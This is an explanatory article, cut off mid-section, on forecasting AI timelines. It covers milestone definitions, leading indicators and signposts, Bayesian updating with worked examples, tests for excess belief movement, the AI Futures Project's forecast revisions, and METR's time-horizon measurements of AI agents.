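# Leading indicators and signposts for updating beliefs about AI timelines

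## What AI timelines are and what can count as evidence about them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect, such as doing most of the mental work that people now do. Researchers, AI companies, governments and investors use these forecasts to decide such things as when to write safety rules or retrain workers. Some forecasters survey experts. Others pool predictions on sites such as Metaculus, model the growth of computing power and algorithms, or extend the trend in a measured ability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the Metaculus median for human-level AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Deciding how to update a timeline further requires settling exactly what it predicts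 and which new facts count as evidence.

### A distribution, not a date

A timeline is a probability distribution that gives, for every future year, the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. People usually quote the median, the date by which that chance reaches 50%, but this leaves out most of what the forecaster believes.

Suppose that at the end of 2026, two forecasters both have a median of the end of 2032 for the milestone. The first gives a 10% chance that it arrives by the end of 2028 and a 90% chance by the end of 2038. The second thinks present methods will either reach the milestone quickly or stall, so she gives 30% by the end of 2028, but only 60% by the end of 2038 and 70% by the end of 2046. She thinks the milestone is three times as likely as the first forecaster does to arrive in the next two years, but she also gives a 30% chance that it takes more than 20 years,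 while he gives at most 10%.

If 2028 ends with no milestone and no other news, each forecaster rules out the dates that have passed and rescales the remaining probabilities. Assuming the probability is spread evenly between the dates just given, his median moves by about nine months, to the autumn of 2033, and hers moves by ten years, to the end of 2042. Their medians used to match and now differ by about nine years, although both forecasters saw the same evidence.

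The most likely year can also differ from the median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario with superhuman AI in 2027, and many readers took the year for a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two differ because timelines are skewed: the milestone cannot arrive before today, but it could arrive decades from now. A discussion on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, adds that growth in computing power and the research workforce slows in later years of a projection, so a milestone missed early takes longer to reach.

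### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition from OpenAI's charter, based on performing most economically valuable work, and point out that it doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make "most". They also describe an attempt by Hendrycks and others to measure AGI with a score based on ten domains of human cognition, on which GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%. Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI" for systems whose intellect would match or exceed that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats with scepticism.

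Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a higher threshold than most of these. To reach it, an AI must match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, and must also learn new skills and adapt to new situations as well as they do.

Automated Coder (AC) is much narrower. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company will run that trial, so anyone dating AC has to infer it from other facts, such as how much faster engineers work with AI than without it. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines AC more briefly as the full automation of coding. This appears stricter, because a company could prefer its AI to its engineers while the engineers still did useful work. The Superhuman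 AI Researcher (SAR) falls between AC and TED-AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 for AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often measure this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. People also use "timelines" for forecasts of other events. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, lists several, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events.

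If an AI agent reliably took month-long software projects from specification to release without help, that would be strong evidence about AC. It would be weaker evidence about TED-AI, because a top surgeon's or litigator's judgement may rest on abilities that the projects didn't require. It would be little evidence about transformative AI until firms used the agent. A doubling of national productivity growth would be strong evidence about transformative AI but hardly any about AC, which might have arrived years before.

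The milestones are linked, but people disagree about how closely. According to thezvi, a Superhuman AI Researcher would quickly build its own successors, so TED-AI would soon follow. Anyone who accepts this should revise their whole timeline in response to evidence about coding or research, while someone who expects long delays in data, experiments or hardware should mainly revise their AC date.

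Survey answers can depend heavily on which milestone the question names. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has been asking machine-learning researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. In the December 2024 round, the date for a 50% chance was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. This 56-year gap is hard to explain, because machines that beat people at every task should be able to fill every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute a similar gap in the previous round partly to the time that economic deployment takes, while the surveyors are not sure of the cause. The wording of the questions probably accounts for some of it.

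Even careful readers mix the definitions up. In their summary Sarma and colleagues give high-level machine intelligence as outperforming humans at every task. In a later chapter they discuss the same survey under a weaker definition from other researchers, about doing most professions as well as a typical person. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, as it states, and the human researchers checked and revised it.)

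### From capability to society

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from AI capability to societal change into three stages. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system, and perhaps before anyone can prove it in a controlled test. Deployment comes when companies build the capability into widely used products and workflows. Society changes when AI begins to have significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

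It is unclear how long the gaps will be. Factories took decades to profit from electricity, but cloud software reaches users almost immediately, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. A sufficiently capable system might even help deploy itself. But a company might keep a capability to itself for legal or strategic reasons, in which case few outsiders would notice the first stage passing.

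An indicator is a quantity that somebody measures repeatedly and that carries information about a timeline. It leads if it moves before the capability or effect in the forecast, and lags if it moves only afterwards. The same indicator can do both, depending on the milestone:

| Kind of indicator | Place on the path | For Automated Coder | For transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and training runs | Before the capability | Leads | Leads |
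| Agents' performance on test tasks | Capability | Leads | Leads |
| Abilities that AI is said to lack | Capability | Leads, if coding needs them | Leads |
| Speed-up of AI research | Capability, with first use inside the lab | Leads, at short range | Leads |
| Revenue and usage | Deployment | Partly leads, with a delay | Leads |
| Workplace adoption | Deployment | Mostly lags | Leads |
| Productivity and employment | Change in society | Lags | Moves with it, or lags |

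Whether revenue is a leading indicator depends on the milestone. Customers pay after a model has proved useful to them, so revenue lags the capability that earned it, but it may rise years before productivity statistics change. Computing power comes before the first of the three stages. Outsiders can observe it comparatively well, but a given amount of it does not determine what a model can do, so Sarma and colleagues treat it as a supplement to the stages.

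To forecast a date from an indicator, someone must decide which value of the indicator corresponds to the milestone, and that step can be the weakest. The AI Futures Project used to use the length of coding task that AI agents could complete to forecast when AC would arrive, but in August 2026 it said it was unclear what length corresponds to AC, or whether any finite length does.

A signpost is more specific than an indicator. It is a stated observation, with a threshold, a date and a source, that people agree in advance will change a forecast if it occurs or fails to occur. The share of AI research that AI systems carry out is an indicator. Sarma and colleagues come close to a signpost when they propose that planners revise their assumptions about longer timelines once AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Their proposal has a threshold, but it doesn't set a deadline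 or name a body to measure the share, so two people could look at the same year and disagree about whether the signpost was passed.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator is worth watching if its likely values differ between the hypotheses in dispute. Almost everyone expects the next large model to beat the last one on standard tests, whether AGI is three years away or thirty, so that result should barely change anyone's timeline. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar criticism of the best-known charts. He argues that evaluators prefer tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier, so high scores might appear whether or not AI can handle a real research job. If he is right, those scores distinguish between the hypotheses less well than they seem to.

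A finding from autumn 2026 did separate them, at least for some people. Anthropic gave METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, deep access to study how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in the most aggressive of their own model forecasts, made less than three months earlier, the chance of that by November was under 4%. They changed their timelines sharply and named METR's work as the largest reason. thezvi, who had expected something like this, made only minor changes.

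Timing matters as much. An indicator should move while there is still time to act on it, and its figures should come out promptly. The answers to the AI Impacts survey were more than 18 months old when the group published them. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will be too slow. But the earlier an indicator moves before its milestone, the more assumptions a forecaster needs to connect the two.

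An indicator should also be hard to game. Test questions leak into training data, developers tune their models to well-known tests, and, according to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They favour tests with new questions every month and question sets with strict access controls. Market prices can also be manipulated, because few people trade on distant dates and a wealthy trader could move the price to support a view they want to promote.

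Finally, someone without a stake in the result should do the measuring. AI companies know best how much AI speeds up their research, but they have commercial reasons to exaggerate the figure or keep it quiet. Lifland and colleagues themselves warn that staff estimates of the speed-up may be too high. METR's study provided much of the outside check needed, but not all of it. thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would have best helped outsiders judge whether the acceleration will last.

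These properties trade off against each other. The speed-up of AI research discriminates well and moves early, but AI companies hold the data. National employment figures, which come from independent statisticians, would be very hard to fake but move late. Sarma and colleagues therefore trust several imperfect signals read together more than any single measure.

### Where forecasts stand

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The Metaculus median from early 2026 is later, at about 2033, and the AI Impacts survey's date for high-level machine intelligence is later still, at 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing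 panel of experts and published its first results in November 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that the panel expected sizable effects on society by 2040, and that the median expert thought AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". That forecast concerns the last of the three stages, so it does not translate into a year for AGI.

Definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2042. Metaculus resolves its questions by criteria that are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, while the AI Impacts survey asked about every task and TED-AI covers only cognitive ones. Timing explains some of it too, because the surveyed researchers answered in December 2024, nearly two years before METR's findings. The rest looks like real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that, more generally, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often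 reach very different conclusions. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. That is a reason to lean earlier than the survey's 2042, though a year and a half is a short test of a forecast made 18 years ahead.

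## How far one observation should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, determines how far an observation should move a forecast. To use it, a forecaster has to judge how probable each possible future seemed beforehand and how probable the observation would be in each of those futures. People who argue over a piece of AI news often accept the same facts but disagree about how probable those facts were.

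### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a forecaster divides the possibilities into three worlds. The milestone arrives before 2030 in the fast world, during the 2030s in the middle world, and in 2040 or later in the slow world. At the start of 2027 she gives these worlds probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. She decides to watch for an AI agent finishing a month-long software project without help by the end of the year. She thinks this has a 60% chance in the fast world, 30% in the middle world and 10% in the slow world.

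The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Between the fast and slow worlds it is 0.6 divided by 0.1, or 6. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

She began with even odds between the fast and slow worlds, so if the agent finishes the project, she should think the fast world six times as probable as the slow one. To get percentages for all three worlds, she multiplies each starting probability by the chance that the agent would finish in that world. This gives 0.18, 0.12 and 0.03, which she divides by their total, 0.33. If the agent fails, she does the same with the chances of failure, which are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9.

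| World | Before | If the agent succeeds | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 55% | 18% |
| Middle | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Slow | 30% | 9% | 40% |

If she spreads each world's probability evenly over its years, her initial median is the beginning of 2035. A success brings it forward to about October 2029, and a failure pushes it back to about September 2037. Success moves the median further because she thought it less likely than failure.

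Two forecasters can agree on all the likelihoods and still move in opposite directions, so one may call a result bullish and the other bearish when both are reasoning correctly. Suppose a trend continues at its old rate, which fits the middle world best, with a probability of 0.4 in the fast world, 0.6 in the middle and 0.2 in the slow. Someone who starts at 60% fast, 30% middle and 10% slow should lower the fast world from 60% to 55%. Someone who starts at 10/30/60 should raise it from 10% to 12%.

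Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Much AI news consists of weak signals, such as another model with a slightly higher score. If the finding carries over, forecasters probably update too much on each launch and too little on the rare result that is much more likely under some timelines than others.

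### Results a forecaster already expected

Before the year is out, the forecaster in the example thinks there is a 33% chance that the agent will succeed and leave her at 55% for the fast world, and a 67% chance that it will fail and leave her at 18%. Weighted by those chances, the two figures average 30%, which is where she started. The same holds for the other worlds. This property is called conservation of expected evidence: nobody can expect, on balance, that future evidence will move a probability in a particular direction. If she could, she should move it now. (A median need not balance in this way, though hers very nearly does.)

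A result she was almost sure of should therefore hardly change her forecast, and an indicator like this is worth watching mainly because it might fail. Suppose she watches instead for the next large model to beat the last one on standard tests, and gives this a 97% chance in the fast world, 95% in the middle and 90% in the slow. If it happens, the fast world rises from 30% to 31%. If it doesn't, the fast world falls to 15% and the slow world rises to 51%.

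METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. How far this should move a forecast depends on what the forecaster already expected. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year. But six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model had reported a speed-up of 1.5x or more. thezvi concludes that many of the large updates that followed METR's report were late corrections by people who should have updated months earlier, when the companies described what was happening internally.

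That is partly right, because anyone who found the companies credible had no reason to wait for METR. But a large update does not prove an earlier mistake, since events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25. The companies also had a commercial interest in the claim, so a sceptic could reasonably give their statements a likelihood ratio near 1, then update substantially when an outside investigator said much the same.

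Repeated updates in one direction are more suspicious. Todd includes his own forecasts among those that proved too slow. In March 2025 he extrapolated existing trends to the end of 2026, and AI passed his figures early. A forecaster who notices that each revision brings the date closer should ask whether the next one will too, and if so, make that revision now. Still, the many forecasts Todd scored covered the same 18 months of the same technology. If one unexpected cause sped everything up, the forecasts all missed the same thing, and the number of misses overstates how badly people reason.

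### Indicators that share a cause

Suppose the agent finishes its month-long project, and a few weeks later the same model gets the top score on a second test of long coding tasks. The forecaster had given this result the same 60%, 30% and 10% chances in the three worlds. If she applies the likelihood ratio of 6 again, the fast world rises from 55% to 73%, and the slow world drops to 2%.

She has counted the same evidence twice. Once she knows that the model can do month-long projects, she should expect it to do well in the second test whichever world she is in. She needs the probability of the second result given both the world and the first result. If this is 95% in the fast world, 90% in the middle one and 85% in the slow one, her probability for the fast world rises only from 55% to 56%.

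Many AI indicators move together, which makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once. A better model raises test scores, speeds up the engineers who use it and brings in revenue, often within the same few months. A forecaster who treats these as three separate confirmations will become far too confident.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began forecasting the Automated Coder (AC) milestone from three quantities: the length of coding tasks that agents complete, how much AI speeds up engineers, and company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him roughly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is better evidence because he guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results. But all three quantities depend on the same AI models, and he supplied all the guesses himself. The post also concedes that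 the forecasters may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. The agreement therefore deserves some weight, but much less than agreement between three unrelated methods would.

A second measurement of the same thing helps show whether the first was accurate. A test of agents can mislead because its tasks are unrealistic, and a staff survey can mislead because people overrate their tools. If both show fast progress, either error is less likely to explain the result. The forecaster learns more about how capable AI is now than about how long the remaining progress will take.

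A second observation can also reverse part of an update, even when it seems to support the same conclusion as the first. In their November 2026 revision, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures from their model in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x that month. The median arrival date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the forecast became later, because a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than the growth in most of the futures that reached 1.7x by November.

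### What the passing of time does

Forecasters who always put AGI the same number of years away, a pattern sceptics sometimes point out, are not necessarily making a mistake. If a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the probability that it is still missing after *n* years is 0.9 to the power *n*, which falls to one half after about 6.6 years. If it has not arrived a year later, the median is still about 6.6 years away, so the forecaster's median date has moved back by a year even though she still assumes the same 10% yearly chance.

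Without other news, the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date falls as the date approaches. If the chance of arrival is 10% a year, the chance within ten years is 65%. If five years pass without AGI, the chance for the remaining five is 41%. Someone who gives the same probability of "AGI by 2030" every year must therefore be receiving news that favours early arrival or making an error.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates the same effect with a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. If he has a 50% chance of a gaffe in each of the last three weeks, his chance of winning starts at one in eight. It rises to one in four after one week without a gaffe and one in two after two. An observer should raise her estimate after each of those weeks, even though nothing happened.

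Forecasters rarely know the yearly chance of reaching a milestone, and this makes a year without it more informative. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the chance is 30% a year, because present methods lead straight to the milestone, or 3% a year, because they don't. Her median is 5.3 years away. After one year without the milestone, she lowers her probability that the 30% rate is correct from 50% to 42%. Her median is now just over seven years away, so the median date has moved back by nearly three years. If a forecaster instead expects the yearly chance to rise as AI improves, her median date will move back by less than a year for each year she waits, and it may not move back at all.

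New data can make a forecaster less certain. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its uncertainty about AC, the project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If the year's evidence points to a later date, the probability spreads over more years, because progress in those later years would be slower and its timing harder to predict.

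### A test for moving too much

Given how often timelines change, it would help to know when a forecaster is changing her mind more than the evidence could justify. Augenblick and Rabin devised a test that needs no judgement about the evidence itself. It uses only the sequence of probabilities that somebody has given for one yes-or-no question, *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to *p*ₙ, and compares two quantities:

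movement = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁)²

uncertainty reduction = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)

The expression *p*(1 − *p*) measures uncertainty and is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for anyone who starts with correct beliefs and updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction. For a single step from *p*, the expected gap between the two equals (2*p* − 1) times the difference between *p* and the expected next probability. For a Bayesian, that difference is zero by conservation of expected evidence. People who move too much therefore tend to drift back towards 50%.

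Two coin tosses illustrate the equality. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. Half the time, the first toss is tails and the chance drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. Otherwise, it rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

Augenblick and Rabin's opening example is an imaginary voter, Abigail, whose probability for a Republican victory goes from 35% to 54%, 78% and then 44%. Her total movement is 0.21, but she has learned nothing on balance, since her uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25. She could still be updating correctly, because real evidence sometimes cancels out. They prove that if a Bayesian starts at 50%, there is at most a 5% chance that her total movement will exceed about 2.07 by the time the answer is known. Their simulations suggest the true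 5% cutoff is nearer 1.31. A forecaster who starts at 50% and then swings between 30% and 70% adds 0.16 with each full swing, so she would need eight swings to pass even the lower figure, which would take more than two years if she publishes every quarter.

The test is much stronger with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. On Betfair, a large betting exchange, price movement nearly equaled uncertainty reduction once the researchers removed very rapid changes. AI forecasters may differ from these groups, but 20% is a reasonable first guess at the excess movement in a typical person's forecasts.

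The test cannot show that a forecaster is too stubborn, because long quiet periods can justify tiny movements. It also doesn't work on arrival dates, the statistic that AI forecasters most often publish. Augenblick and Rabin show that a sequence of expected values, such as expected arrival dates, can swing by any amount without breaking Bayes' rule. The size of a reasonable swing depends on how widely the possible dates spread, which can't be determined from a single date. Medians have the same problem. To show that a group changes its mind too freely, critics need its probabilities for a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, recorded at every revision.

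### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its timelines four times between December 2025 and November 2026, and gave reasons each time. Only some of the changes came from new facts about AI.

| Revision | Change in forecast dates | New data | Changes to the model | Changes to what is forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Model's median for coding automation three to five years later | A smaller part of the change | New model in place of the one behind *AI 2027* | AC in place of a slightly harder coding milestone |
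| April 2026 | AC: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding agents | METR's new set of tasks; a lower requirement for AC | None |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New estimates of speed-up and revenue | Two more ways to date AC | Dates now assume the fastest technically feasible progress |
| November 2026 | SAR: Kokotajlo from the end of 2028 to 2027, Lifland from about 2030 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | Simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the model | SAR, not AC, as the headline milestone |

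Some of the apparent movement came from comparing different things. In the interview *AXRP's Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median was already later when the scenario was published, so comparing 2027 with the medians of December 2025 overstated how far the forecasts had moved since publication. In response to news coverage of the change, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set out the history in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and described the shifts as gradual. They also changed their website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default instead of Lifland's. Their medians for AC were then about two years apart, so a returning visitor could have seen the date jump forward even though neither man had changed his forecast.

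The August decision to assume the fastest feasible progress had a similar effect. The group admitted that it had not been clear about this before. Its supporting documents implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Leaving out slowdowns makes a forecast earlier without any new evidence about how fast AI is improving.

The December revision is the clearest case of a forecast changing because of better modelling, which shifted the median by more than the new data did. This fits poorly with the textbook account of updating, in which a perfect Bayesian would already have worked out the consequences of her beliefs. Real forecasters find mistakes in their reasoning, and they can allow for this beforehand, as Lifland did. The old model gave December 2028 for its coding milestone, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the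 model to have flaws he couldn't see. When the new model came out, his median for the slightly easier AC milestone moved to early 2032, a shift of one to two years, which was smaller than the model's.

Three months later, his forecast was back at 2030. The AI Futures Project attributed the April revision mainly to coding agents improving faster than it had expected, although METR's new tasks and the lower requirement for AC also contributed. Its supporting evidence included *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which put progress at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. A new set of test tasks can change a measured trend without any change in the models, so only part of the year-and-a-half revision is a response to events.

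In August the medians barely moved, but the forecasters grew somewhat more confident. Halstead thought the model was too confident. It gave AC a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80% to allow for unknown errors. Lifland also moved his forecast later for this reason. An allowance for unknown errors should usually widen a forecast in both directions, but this one mostly moved it later. The next large surprise, METR's report, pointed to an earlier date.

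November's revision was the largest response to new data. One way to check it is to work backwards from the change in odds. Suppose Lifland had given a 15% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 and now gives 55%. His odds have gone from about 0.18 to 1.22, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 7. A revision of that size is justified only if the new evidence was about seven times as probable in a world where SAR arrives by then as in one where it doesn't.

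In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he largely endorsed METR's findings at first but became less comfortable with them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a big part of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. Greenblatt's model of AI progress implies that doubling the growth rate of this experimental computing power would speed up progress by 1.24x, with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli expects experimental computing power to matter about as much as AI's help to researchers. If he is right, METR's result was fairly probable even in slower worlds, and the likelihood ratio falls. His argument doesn't remove the update, though. He thinks Anthropic would have bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, so his explanation still attributes some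 of the acceleration to AI.

METR's figure is also only an estimate. Suppose METR's work would be eight times as likely to point to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x if that speed-up were real than if it were not. The group's most aggressive model had put the probability of such a speed-up at 4% at most, and METR's result would raise that 4% to only 25%. Lifland and colleagues put the probability higher because they had other evidence and had lost some trust in the model, though they reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong with it. Their various methods put SAR between February 2027 and mid-2028, but several of these methods start from figures about one company, Anthropic, and could all be wrong together.

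Tadepalli's other main objection is about Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). People with long timelines often accept that AI may automate AI research, but expect the step to all other expert work to stall for lack of data from outside the field. METR's report does not bear on that step, so its likelihood ratio there is about 1. Someone who accepts this still has to raise her forecast for TED-AI if she now thinks SAR is more likely. If her chance of SAR by the end of 2027 rises from 15% to 60%, and she keeps the chance that TED-AI would follow by then at 30%, her probability for TED-AI quadruples from 4.5% to 18%, about half of the 35% at the bottom of Lifland and colleagues' range.

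## The length of tasks AI agents can complete

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Many timeline forecasts now rely on it because it puts very different tests into one familiar unit and has grown steadily enough to extrapolate. A 50% horizon of 16 hours means that an agent has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two working days, however long the agent takes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which makes its own projection of the trend, notes that such a horizon does not mean the agent can work unattended for 16 hours.

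### How METR measures a horizon

METR begins by choosing tasks with outcomes that a program can check, because software marks every answer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A mid-length task, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out the rules for converting data between two formats from examples and write a program that applies them. One of the longer tasks, which takes eight hours, is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

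METR then times skilled people on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no human times for them.

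Next, each agent (an AI model plus the software that lets it run commands and use tools) attempts every task about eight times. METR records whether each run succeeds. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is roughly the score the human professionals achieved.

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

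P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and METR adjusts *h* and β until the curve fits the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* × e^(−1.39/β).

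Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 12% of fifty-hour tasks. Doubling that horizon would raise its success rate on five-hour tasks only from 50% to 64%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If so, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but the measured gap is wider. Somebody who can't check an agent's work would want a success rate well above 80%, but Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

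Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build in the steady growth.

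### The series from 2019 to November 2026

In the 2025 paper, horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), and the 80% horizons doubled every 204 days.

Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The first five rows below come from that release. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 appears in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

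| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

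The series of measurements on these tasks ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which measured 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

The doubling time depends on which models the trend includes. In Time Horizon 1.1, it is 197 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It also depends on the tasks used, and was 165 days for models since 2023 on the old set. Switching to the new set lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

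METR released its next set of tasks, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models do worse on tasks that need judgement.

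The reported doubling time is 3.6 months (about 110 days), which means tenfold growth a year. This falls between the doubling times of 89 and 131 days in Time Horizon 1.1, so it confirms the faster recent pace but doesn't indicate a further speedup.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that while a company spends little on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, it can multiply that spending quickly. But once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of all computing power, spending on it can grow little faster than the total. The rise in doubling time from 89 days to 110 could be the start of that slowdown or a result of the change in tasks, since the previous change of tasks moved the doubling time by about a fifth.

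### Converting a horizon into a date

The conversion takes one line of arithmetic:

months to wait = doubling time in months × log₂(milestone horizon ÷ current horizon)

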